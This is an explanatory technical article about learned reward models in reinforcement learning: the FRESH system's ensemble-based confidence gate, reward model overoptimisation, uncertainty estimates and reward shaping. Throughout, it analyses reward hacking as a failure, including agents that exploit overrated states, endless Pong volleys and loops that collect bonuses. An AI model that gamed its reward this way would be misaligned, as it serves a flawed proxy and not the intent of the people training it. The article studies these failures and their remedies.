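# Ignoring a learned reward model where it is uncertain: confidence thresholds for reward and feedback predictions in reinforcement learning

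## Why a learned reward model can lead an agent into bad states

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (such as the pixels of a video game), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the subscript counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models, treating the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

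Reinforcement learning assumes that somebody can specify the reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but it may be sparse. If points arrive only at the end of a level, thousands of earlier actions earn nothing and the agent has little to learn from. Tasks such as scrambling an egg or writing a helpful answer have no score. People can still tell good results from bad ones, so a common remedy is to collect some human judgements and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the rest.

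The judgements are mainly ratings or comparisons. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) used ratings in *FRESH*, a system for Atari games. A person marks states and actions as good or bad, and a network learns to predict the marks. Its predictions supplement the game's own sparse reward. This kind of reward model is called a feedback model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agents learned from judgements on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

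To get from comparisons to rewards, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A (for a clip, the sum over its steps). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every reward would fit the data equally well. A reward of zero therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale.

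### A number for every input

A trained network returns a number for any input of the right size, even a state unlike anything in its training data, and the number doesn't indicate whether the state was familiar. Xiao and colleagues want a way to reject outputs because an arbitrary number on a new state could lead the agent into bad states.

Far from its training data, a network's prediction is arbitrary but not random, because it continues a slope with no training examples there to support it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data, the output along any direction from the origin becomes a straight line, with linear fits reaching an R² above 0.99. They proved this for very wide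 two-layer networks and saw the same behaviour in experiments at other depths and widths. Such a network can get a linear target right everywhere if its data cover enough directions, but it gets quadratics, cosines and square roots wrong outside the data. Smoother units do not obviously help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also diverges on both sides of its data.

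In a toy example, the true reward is 0.8x until it reaches 1, at x = 1.25, and stays at 1 after that. The training data are slightly noisy and lie between x = 0 and x = 1. Five models, each a straight line through the origin, fit the data with slopes of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90.

| | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.8 | 1 |
| Lowest and highest prediction | 0.7 and 0.9 | 7 and 9 |
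| Mean prediction | 0.8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of the five | 0.08 | 0.8 |

If x = 10 is the furthest point within reach, an agent that maximises the mean prediction goes there, expecting a reward of 8 and getting 1. The spread among the five lines grows tenfold on the way, so a rule that rejects predictions with a large spread would reject this one. But the lines scatter around 8, and the true reward is about nine standard deviations lower. All five err in the same direction because none of them can bend, a mistake common to all the models that is called shared error. The spread reflects uncertainty about the slope, but not about whether a straight line is the right shape.

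### Why optimisation is harder on a model than a test

The five lines would do very well in a pre-deployment test on held-out data, but that test averages the error over inputs like the training data. An agent instead searches for inputs with high predictions, and finds both good states and states that the model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three outputs. A generator produces outputs of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model mixes true quality with a spurious feature, so it scores the rare, worst output highest. The model looks accurate on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. Average quality before training is 0.74. Training then multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ). As λ shrinks, which means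 stronger optimisation, probability shifts towards the third output and average quality falls towards 0.4, even though the reward model itself does not change.

In 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons of clips from the start of the agent's training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely fixed the problem.

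### Overoptimisation, measured

Overoptimisation is the pattern in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022; published in conference proceedings in 2023). Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

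They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from its starting point, two simple curves fit the gold score:

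best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the optimisation has done net harm. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gold score fell less with larger proxies and more training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, had an effect similar to stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

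Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the proxy failing outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this is no longer true. They offer this as an interpretation and did not isolate it experimentally. Independent noise in the proxy could not cause the fall by itself. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would bring on average Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. That is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. If Gao and colleagues are right, the damage comes from unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones an uncertainty estimate should flag.

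The gold model is itself only a model, and the setup leaves out any gap between what people label and what they want. Within those limits, later work supports the finding. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the pattern with open models, and did so again after flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes.

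Gao and colleagues could not establish the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. In the experiments, the best gain followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M), though plain log M fitted nearly as well. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. More data therefore helps, but slowly enough that it is worth asking whether the reward model's weak spots can be found and avoided instead.

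### Two kinds of uncertainty, and why a high probability is neither

A prediction can be uncertain because the labels are noisy or because the model has seen too little data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the second kind, epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data would reduce. More data would not reduce label noise, which is considerable here. Coste and colleagues put the usual agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

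Several models trained for the same task can separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. The epistemic part is the entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability) of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If two models both give 50% to "A is better", the difference is zero and all the uncertainty is noise. Disagreement between the models is a greater concern for a reward model. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but each model alone is nearly certain, so almost all the uncertainty is epistemic.

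A single network's output probability can't replace the extra models as a measure of confidence, because it can be high even far from the training data. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. With two classes, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch how a network can assign a point far from the data to class 1 with probability 1, even though the function that produces this probability is almost unconstrained there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the highest softmax probability tends to 1 as an input moves away in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network. Far enough out, each class score changes linearly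 with distance, so the gaps between scores with different slopes grow without limit. Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence therefore cannot help, since the inputs that should be rejected get the highest confidence.

If the values of the five lines are raw scores for "good" and the score for "bad" is zero, the softmax turns the middle line into a probability of 69% at x = 1 and 99.97% at x = 10. Between those points, the standard deviation of the five probabilities falls from 0.017 to 0.0003, even though that of the raw scores rises tenfold. So if the designer measures disagreement after the softmax, a threshold can reject the prediction at x = 1 and accept the one at x = 10, where the raw scores disagree more.

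In practice, softmax confidence is more useful than the theorem suggests. Pixel values have a limited range, so an image cannot be infinitely far from the data, and *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) finds that softmax confidence does moderately well at detecting unfamiliar images on common benchmarks. However, the study deliberately excludes adversarial inputs, and an agent searching for high predictions is likely to find inputs that resemble those more than they resemble benchmark images.

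### Confidence from an ensemble or from dropout

The usual substitute is an ensemble: K networks trained for the same task, whose predictions should coincide where the data pin them down and scatter where they do not. The mean of the predictions serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the disagreement:

r̂(s) = (1/K) Σ rₖ(s)  and  u(s) = √[ Σ (rₖ(s) − r̂(s))² / (K − 1) ]

The ensemble's members must differ, and the simplest way to achieve this is to change the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, with five networks as the default. An older statistical method, the bootstrap, trains each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the full dataset. Each sample contains only about 63%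 of the distinct examples, which made the networks worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. Christiano and colleagues used the bootstrap anyway, with three predictors. Jain and Bates later compared the two sources of variety on several classification tasks and found that randomness in training accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their theory assumes that the network can represent the correct function, which the five straight lines cannot do.

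An ensemble of full copies of a large network takes a lot of compute. A lighter design shares the early layers (the trunk) and gives each member only its own final layers (a head). FRESH uses this design with bootstrapped heads. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, lists the current variants as small heads on a pretrained language model or low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of extra weights. But every head misses whatever the shared trunk fails to represent.

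Dropout is the main alternative. It switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times and use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. This requires only one network, which can be any network already trained with dropout. On a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, their ordinary network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence far beyond the data. Leaving dropout on still gave a nonsensical prediction, but with a large estimated uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues preferred an ensemble because the repeated passes take time. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles matched or beat dropout in their tests. They also found that uncertainty estimates were better when each network was trained to predict its own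 variance as well than when they used only the spread of point predictions, which is the quantity in the formula above.

### The gate

With a disagreement u(s) in hand, the remedy takes one line. Define the confidence as c(s) = 1 − u(s), choose a threshold β, and let the agent receive

r(s) = r̂(s) if c(s) > 1 − β, and a fallback value otherwise.

This rule is a gate with a condition equivalent to u(s) < β, and FRESH uses a fallback of zero. If we apply a gate with the same fallback to the raw scores of the five lines, β = 0.5 accepts predictions up to about x = 6.3. The agent settles there, where the predicted reward is 5.1 but the true reward is 1. With β = 0.1, the limit drops to about x = 1.26, where the prediction of 1.01 is nearly correct. In both cases, the agent settles at the edge of the accepted range because the highest accepted prediction is there.

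## The case for rejecting uncertain predictions

In the five-line example, the agent relied only on the reward model, so it stopped wherever the gate stopped it. Rejection is more attractive when the agent has a second source of reward that is rare but correct. A wrong prediction can then lead the agent away from its goal, but if a prediction is missing, the agent only learns as slowly as it would have without help. Xiao and colleagues designed FRESH for this situation. They keep the game's own reward throughout, partly so that an operator's mistakes do not limit what the agent can achieve.

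Both of their test games give rewards late. In Bowling, the player gets two balls in each of ten rounds, and knocking down every pin with one ball earns nothing until the end of the next turn. The delay is longer in Skiing, where the player races downhill through gates. As Badia, Piot and colleagues explain in *Agent57* (2020), each missed gate adds five seconds, and the reward arrives only at the bottom. If an agent misses the second gate, a person watching can see the mistake at once, but the agent is penalized only at the end of the run and has no way to tell which of its many moves was to blame.

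### From TAMER to FRESH

FRESH descends from TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A trainer watches the agent live and rates its behaviour numerically. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without looking further ahead or using any reward from the environment. The original function was linear, which is too simple for raw pixels, so *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep network. Because people react with a delay, Warnell and colleagues applied each rating to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. They also pretrained the image layers on frames from random play, so the ratings had to train only a small network. Nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 ratings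 per session. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the agents' average score passed that of a professional games tester. Linear TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. Neither version measures confidence, so the agent acts on Ĥ's predicted ratings in every state.

Xiao and colleagues changed the kind of feedback a person provides. Their operator watches recordings of the agent's past play, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. The operator can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, and neither is used to train the network. Xiao and colleagues argue that people find it easier to call a move good or bad than to put a number on it. The operator judges an action by whether it is the best move in the current position, even a hopeless one, and judges a state more broadly by the rewards likely to follow from it.

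The feedback model learns both. For states, it outputs a probability g(s) that the state is good. For actions, it assumes that each state has exactly one best action and outputs a probability fᵃ(s) for each candidate, with the probabilities adding up to one. If the operator gives action a the mark h (1 for good, 0 for bad), the training loss is

L = −h log fᵃ(s) − (1 − h) log(1 − fᵃ(s))

A "good" mark raises fᵃ(s), while a "bad" mark lowers it without showing which other action's value should rise. In the experiments, operators gave about five "bad" marks for every "good" one. Bowling has four actions (do nothing, up, down and fire), so most marks on actions ruled out one and left three.

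### Ten heads and their masks

The feedback model has a shared trunk with the same image layers as a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard Atari agent, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The trunk feeds ten heads for actions and ten for states, each with three layers of its own. The input is four consecutive greyscale frames. Xiao and colleagues cut out the region that shows the score so that the model can't use it.

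To make the heads differ, FRESH starts each one from different random weights and uses a form of the bootstrap that works while data are still arriving. Whenever the operator gives a mark, the program stores it with a mask of ten random zeros and ones, one digit per head. A head trains only on marks for which its digit is one. If each digit were a fair coin toss, each head would train on about 250 of 500 marks and share about half of those with any other head. The program has to store the masks because FRESH retrains on all the marks whenever enough new ones have come in. If it drew new masks each time, every head would eventually train on every mark, and one source of disagreement would fade.

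### From ten opinions to one bonus

The predicted best action is the one with the highest average probability across the ten heads, and the model predicts that a state is good if the average of g(s) exceeds 0.5. The confidence is again one minus the disagreement, with separate values c_a for actions and c_s for states. Two thresholds, β_a and β_s, then decide which predictions count:

r_a = 1 if the agent took the predicted best action and c_a > 1 − β_a; otherwise 0

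r_s = 1 if the model predicts that the new state is good and c_s > 1 − β_s; otherwise 0

r = r_e + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s

Here r_e is the game's own reward. The main experiments use β_a = 1.0 and β_s = 0.02.

A rejected prediction adds zero, so the agent still receives r_e. But a confident "bad" also adds zero. FRESH never subtracts anything for a bad state or a bad move, which means that the gate only ever withholds a bonus. It cannot suppress a false alarm because there are no alarms. It also follows that zero is not a neutral value here. An unfamiliar state earns the same bonus as a state known to be bad, and less than a familiar good one, so the agent has a mild incentive to stay where the feedback model is sure of itself. (Some other methods go further and end the episode in a penalised "halt" state.)

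The weights are large enough to matter beside the game reward. Xiao and colleagues clip r_e to between −1 and 1 at each step, as the original DQN did. A step with both bonuses adds 0.3, so four such steps outweigh the largest reward the game can give in one step. In Skiing, clipping also removes most of the information in the final penalty, because missing one gate and missing twenty both give −1. An agent trained this way has to learn about the gates mainly from people's marks. The correct reward is always present, as the case for rejection requires, but it does little to offset a wrong prediction that isn't rejected.

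### An action confidence that depends on the numbering

The formula for c_a has a flaw. Each head j has a favourite action p_j, and FRESH takes the standard deviation of these favourites. Because actions are labels, this standard deviation has to be computed from the numbers that the program happens to assign to them. Suppose these numbers follow the order in which Xiao and colleagues list the Bowling actions: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for up, 2 for down and 3 for fire.

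If five heads favour action 0 and five favour action 1, the mean is 0.5 and each vote lies 0.5 away from it, so the squared deviations add up to 2.5. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.53, so the confidence is 0.47. At β_a = 1.0, the prediction passes because the confidence only has to exceed zero. If eight heads favour action 0 and two favour action 3, the mean is 0.6, the squared deviations add up to 8 × 0.36 + 2 × 5.76 = 14.4, and the standard deviation is 1.26. The confidence is then −0.26, and the prediction fails.

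| Favourites of the ten heads | Confidence | β_a = 1.0 | β_a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for action 0 | 1.00 | passes | passes |
| 7 for action 0, 3 for action 1 | 0.52 | passes | passes |
| 5 for action 0, 5 for action 1 | 0.47 | passes | fails |
| 9 for action 0, 1 for action 3 | 0.05 | passes | fails |
| 8 for action 0, 2 for action 3 | −0.26 | fails | fails |

So the gate accepts an even split and rejects a four-to-one majority. Renumbering the actions would reverse both decisions, even with the same heads and the same game. At β_a = 1.0, the gate never rejects a split between two actions with neighbouring numbers, because the worst case, an even split, scores 0.47. Skiing has only three actions. If left and right are numbers 1 and 2, as in the order Xiao and colleagues give, the gate will always accept ten heads split evenly between them. The only splits it rejects are five to five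 and six to four between doing nothing and going right.

Using only each head's favourite action also discards how strongly the head prefers it. Ten heads that each give "up" 26% and every other action slightly less than 25% count as unanimous, with a confidence of 1. The share of heads that favour the predicted action would at least rank the examples correctly (50% for the tie, 80% for the majority). Like that share, the entropy measure of epistemic uncertainty does not depend on how the actions are numbered.

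### The confidence for states

For states, Xiao and colleagues write only that they compute the confidence "similarly", which could mean the spread of ten yes/no votes or of ten probabilities. It must be the spread of probabilities, because the reported share of predictions kept is about 85% at a threshold of 0.02 and about 97% at 0.2. With ten yes/no votes, the smallest disagreement is nine to one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32. Both thresholds would then accept only unanimous votes and keep the same share of predictions.

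This avoids the numbering problem but brings back the softmax problem from the example of the five lines. If five heads give 52.5% and five give 47.5%, the standard deviation is 0.026, which is above the threshold of 0.02, so the gate rejects the prediction. If five give 99.3% and five give 99.995%, the standard deviation is 0.0035 and the prediction passes easily, although the raw scores are 25 times further apart than in the first case. A threshold of 0.02 is therefore very strict for probabilities in the middle of the range and very lax near the ends. 85% of outputs passed, which suggests that most were near the ends.

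### Bowling and Skiing

Training starts with 100 recordings of random play, sorted so that the operator sees those with the highest total reward first. The operator gives 500 marks in Bowling or 5,000 in Skiing, and these train the first feedback model. The DQN then starts learning from the combined reward r. The operator adds marks every 30 episodes, and the feedback model retrains after every 300 new marks. Xiao and colleagues ran this five times per game, with different feedback and starting weights each time.

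FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, a reported 21.4% above a human expert, and its best score was over 200. The best reported Bowling score for a conventional agent is 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH averaged −4400, level with the expert. The feedback model can also play by itself, by choosing the action it predicts is best in each state. The full system beat it in Skiing, which is decent evidence that the agent did more than copy the operator's judgement.

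It is much weaker evidence for the gate. Xiao and colleagues themselves report that Deep TAMER, which has no gate, no ensemble and no access to the game's reward, averages about 180 in Bowling. The comparison isn't controlled, since the people, the amount of feedback and the learning algorithm all differ. Still, a gap of seven points makes a large effect of rejection unlikely. Most of the gain over conventional agents presumably came from having human feedback at all. There is no Deep TAMER score for Skiing to compare.

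FRESH's scores are now out of date, and its Bowling result was already behind the best conventional agents when it appeared in May 2020. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the agent MuZero, had listed Bowling scores of 260 for MuZero and 219.5 for an older agent called R2D2. It also uses a human score of 160.7, which reduces FRESH's lead over humans to 16%. Two months before FRESH came out, Badia and colleagues' Agent57 had reached −4203 in Skiing and 251 in Bowling without human feedback. Agent57 trains a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely greedy, and learns which of them to use and how far ahead to look.

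That took an enormous amount of play, as the scores in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) show. Its own agent, MEME, then removed most of the cost:

| | Frames of play | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 | −25,261 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 | −4,289 |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 | −3,402 |
| FRESH | with human feedback | 187 | −4,400 |

Bowling and Skiing remain hard for most agents with a modest amount of training. After 10 million frames, the agents in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scored between 29 and 101 in Bowling and between about −19,600 and −30,000 in Skiing. Results in Bowling are mixed at 200 million frames. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists 43 points for Rainbow and 250 for DreamerV3. Skiing is still difficult at 200 million frames.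 *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports scores between roughly −14,700 and −29,900 for five agents, including DreamerV3 and the paper's own, against a human baseline of −4337. A few thousand labels from a person can therefore still replace a great deal of experience, even though experience alone is now known to be enough.

### What the ablations isolate

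Xiao and colleagues tested which parts matter by changing them one at a time in Bowling, starting with the type of feedback. Feedback on both actions and states gave the best results. Feedback on actions alone did almost as well and still beat the human expert, but feedback on states alone was not enough to guide the agent.

They then tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 heads. With one head, the average score dropped below the human expert's and varied widely. Ten heads gave the highest average and the least variation. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that five heads estimate confidence too poorly and that twenty make training harder.

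Comparing one head with ten does not separate the value of rejecting predictions from the value of averaging them, so the result for one head does not prove that the agent needs the gate. A single head has no spread, so there is nothing to gate. It also gives only one prediction, whereas ten heads give an average, which is steadier even if the agent accepts every prediction.

The threshold experiment does separate them, because it keeps ten heads and includes a run with no threshold at all. These are the approximate shares of outputs that each setting lets through:

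| β_a | β_s | Actions kept | States kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 97% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 97% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 85% | 85% |

The third setting, which rejected about 3% of action outputs and 15% of state outputs, gave the highest average score and the least variation. Xiao and colleagues attribute the worse results in the other settings to accepting or rejecting too much. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the gate in their work, and it favours a gate that rejects only a small share of outputs.

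Even those shares overstate how often the gate changed anything. Rejecting a "bad" prediction about a state has no effect, since "bad" adds zero. Rejecting a prediction about an action matters only if the agent took that action. Most of the rejected predictions were about states, and these contribute little in this game, according to the experiment on feedback types. A few rejections could still be decisive if they come at critical moments, such as the release of the ball. But Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the rejected predictions were wrong, or whether they were wrong more often than the accepted ones. Discarding 3% and 15% of the outputs at random would have been a useful control. If the agent had done just as well, the benefit would have come from weaker feedback in general rather than from catching errors.

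The failure of the stricter action setting is also hard to interpret. At β_a = 0.5 the gate now correctly rejects an even split between two neighbouring actions. But it also rejects a nine-to-one majority if the one dissenting vote is for an action two or more numbers away. So the lower score might come from rejecting 15% of the advice on actions, or from the odd way the formula picks that 15%.

The source of the marks may also have favoured the configuration that performed best in both comparisons. Because human feedback is expensive, Xiao and colleagues reused the marks from the main experiments and trained the feedback model once, at the start. They had collected those marks from agents running with that same configuration, ten heads and thresholds of 1.0 and 0.02, so the labelled states were ones it tends to visit.

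### Cycling, which no confidence threshold can prevent

Early in training, the agent sometimes got stuck collecting bonuses without playing the game. Xiao and colleagues call this the cycling problem and attribute it to feedback that is not yet diverse enough. They added a penalty that offsets the bonus whenever two consecutive states are almost identical. This worked in their experiments, but it requires another hand-chosen threshold and is more reliable at catching an agent that stands still than one that moves in a larger loop.

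An agent can cycle for bonuses even when the predictions are correct. Suppose that state B is good and state A is not, and that the agent can move back and forth between them. FRESH adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent arrives in B. If γ is 0.99 and the agent arrives on every second step, the discounted bonuses sum to 0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), or about 5, which is five times the largest clipped reward the game can give in one step. The operator has marked B as good and all ten heads predict the same, so the gate allows the bonus every time. The gate may even make the loop more attractive compared with its surroundings, because the states outside it are unfamiliar and get no bonus.

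Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to cycle. Ng, Harada and Russell published the method in 1999. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and pays for the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, moving into B earns 0.99. Moving back to A costs 1 one step later, which is worth −0.99 after discounting. The round trip earns exactly zero. Staying in B costs 0.01 per step. Over an endless run, the payments cancel in pairs:

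[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The policy that was best under the game's reward therefore stays the best even if the potential is wrong, although a wrong potential can slow learning by sending the agent in the wrong direction. For an agent with a correct game reward, this guarantee is stronger than the one a gate offers, because it also covers predictions that are confident but wrong.

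Xiao and colleagues suggest turning the feedback model's output into a potential as future work. The lead author had worked on potential-based methods, and his poster, Xiao (2020), presents that work next to FRESH. But designers have usually had to specify potentials in advance, which has restricted potential-based methods to small state spaces. A potential taken from the feedback model would also change each time the model retrains, whereas the simple proof above assumes a fixed one (Devlin and Kudenko extended it to changing potentials in 2012). Finally, the potential would need to be defined over pairs of states and actions, because most of the useful feedback in Bowling concerned actions.

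The guarantee is useful only when the environment supplies its own reward, because potential-based shaping preserves which policies are best under that reward. If people's judgements are the only source of reward, as they can be for a language model, all policies are equally good before shaping and remain so after it, and the human feedback has no influence on which policy is best. The learned reward must then be able to change the agent's goal, and the designer needs some other protection against errors in that reward.

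### Later systems took the ensemble and left the gate

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, borrowed the shared trunk with several heads from FRESH to improve their uncertainty estimates, but did not borrow the threshold. Deep Policy Shaping, their system, treats feedback as advice about the policy. Its feedback network estimates the probability that each action is optimal, and the system multiplies these estimates by the learning agent's action probabilities. If the network gives every action 50%, the multiplication changes nothing, so an undecided network has no influence even without a threshold. The system also moves the estimates towards 50% as training goes on, so the agent gradually comes to rely on its own experience.

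A test of Deep Policy Shaping used a simulated robot arm, with a trained agent in place of the human and 100 random choices of settings. With perfect feedback, the method beat a plain DQN by 16%, measured by the area under the learning curve. When a quarter of the feedback was wrong, the lead was about 4% and no longer statistically significant, and when 40% was wrong, there was no lead. FRESH was never tested this way. Random errors in feedback are label noise, and heads trained on enough equally noisy feedback may come to agree with each other, so a gate based on disagreement probably would not filter out these errors.

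Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the original formula in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. Their system, ITERS, adds a weighted output of a learned network to the environment's reward, again with no confidence gate. A user marks stretches of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong, for instance by pointing to one feature of the state. The program then generates many variants of each stretch, keeping the important part fixed and randomising the rest. This makes more states familiar to the network before training, rather than rejecting its predictions in unfamiliar ones.

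The case for rejecting predictions assumes that the environment's own reward is a sound fallback, but Gajcin and colleagues test ITERS on tasks where that reward is wrong. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal on a small grid, and the reward penalizes stepping forward but not turning. An agent trained on this reward alone learns to turn on the spot and never reaches the goal. ITERS uses human feedback to correct this behavior. If it had a gate like the one in FRESH, every rejected prediction would leave the agent with only the faulty reward.

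## What should replace a rejected prediction: nothing, a dropped sample or a penalty

When a gate rejects a prediction, the agent still has to receive something in its place. FRESH uses zero, which does limited harm because its bonuses are never negative and the agent still receives the game's own reward. But when a reward model supplies the entire reward, the fallback is the agent's only reward signal in an unfamiliar state, and a bad choice can defeat the purpose of the gate.

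Suppose every familiar state scores −1 per step and every rejected prediction is replaced with 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying in familiar states forever gives a return of −1/(1 − γ) = −100, while staying in unfamiliar ones gives 0. The agent therefore seeks out the states where the reward model is least reliable. If familiar states score +1 instead, the returns are 100 and 0, and the agent avoids unfamiliar states. Its preference reverses because the scores of familiar states changed, although it has learned nothing about the unfamiliar ones.

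Even when all other rewards are positive, a reward of zero may not deter an agent from taking a step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. The expert walks from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. In the ideal case, the first step earns −log(1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.69 and the second −log(1 − 2/3) ≈ 1.10. Stepping back from the midpoint earns about zero, because the expert never did it. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. Going back once and repeating the first step before continuing to the goal is worth 2.44, so the agent takes the unrewarded step back to collect the first reward twice. It would do the same if the step back earned zero because a gate had rejected its predicted reward.

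*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* raises the same objection to rewards that are never negative. The usual solution is to let rewards take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) considers a reward of +R for the expert's action and −R for any other. In the three-state example, the detour then has a return of 1.96R and the direct route 1.99R, so the agent no longer gains by looping.

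Ending an episode also implicitly assigns a reward of zero, since the agent receives nothing afterwards. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that all-positive rewards therefore act as a bonus for surviving, while all-negative rewards teach agents to end the episode early. They add a state for what follows the end of an episode and learn its reward instead of assuming it is zero.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

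In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy without changing their ranking. With a gate, the ranking can change because the constant shifts the accepted scores but not the fallback. The constant then determines whether the agent seeks or avoids unfamiliar situations.

Reward models trained on comparisons contain an arbitrary constant, because comparisons don't determine which reward counts as zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that with language models this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A network could fit the comparisons perfectly while scoring typical answers to a cooking question around 7 and typical answers to a legal question around −4. Replacing uncertain predictions with zero would then punish unfamiliar answers about cooking and reward unfamiliar answers about law.

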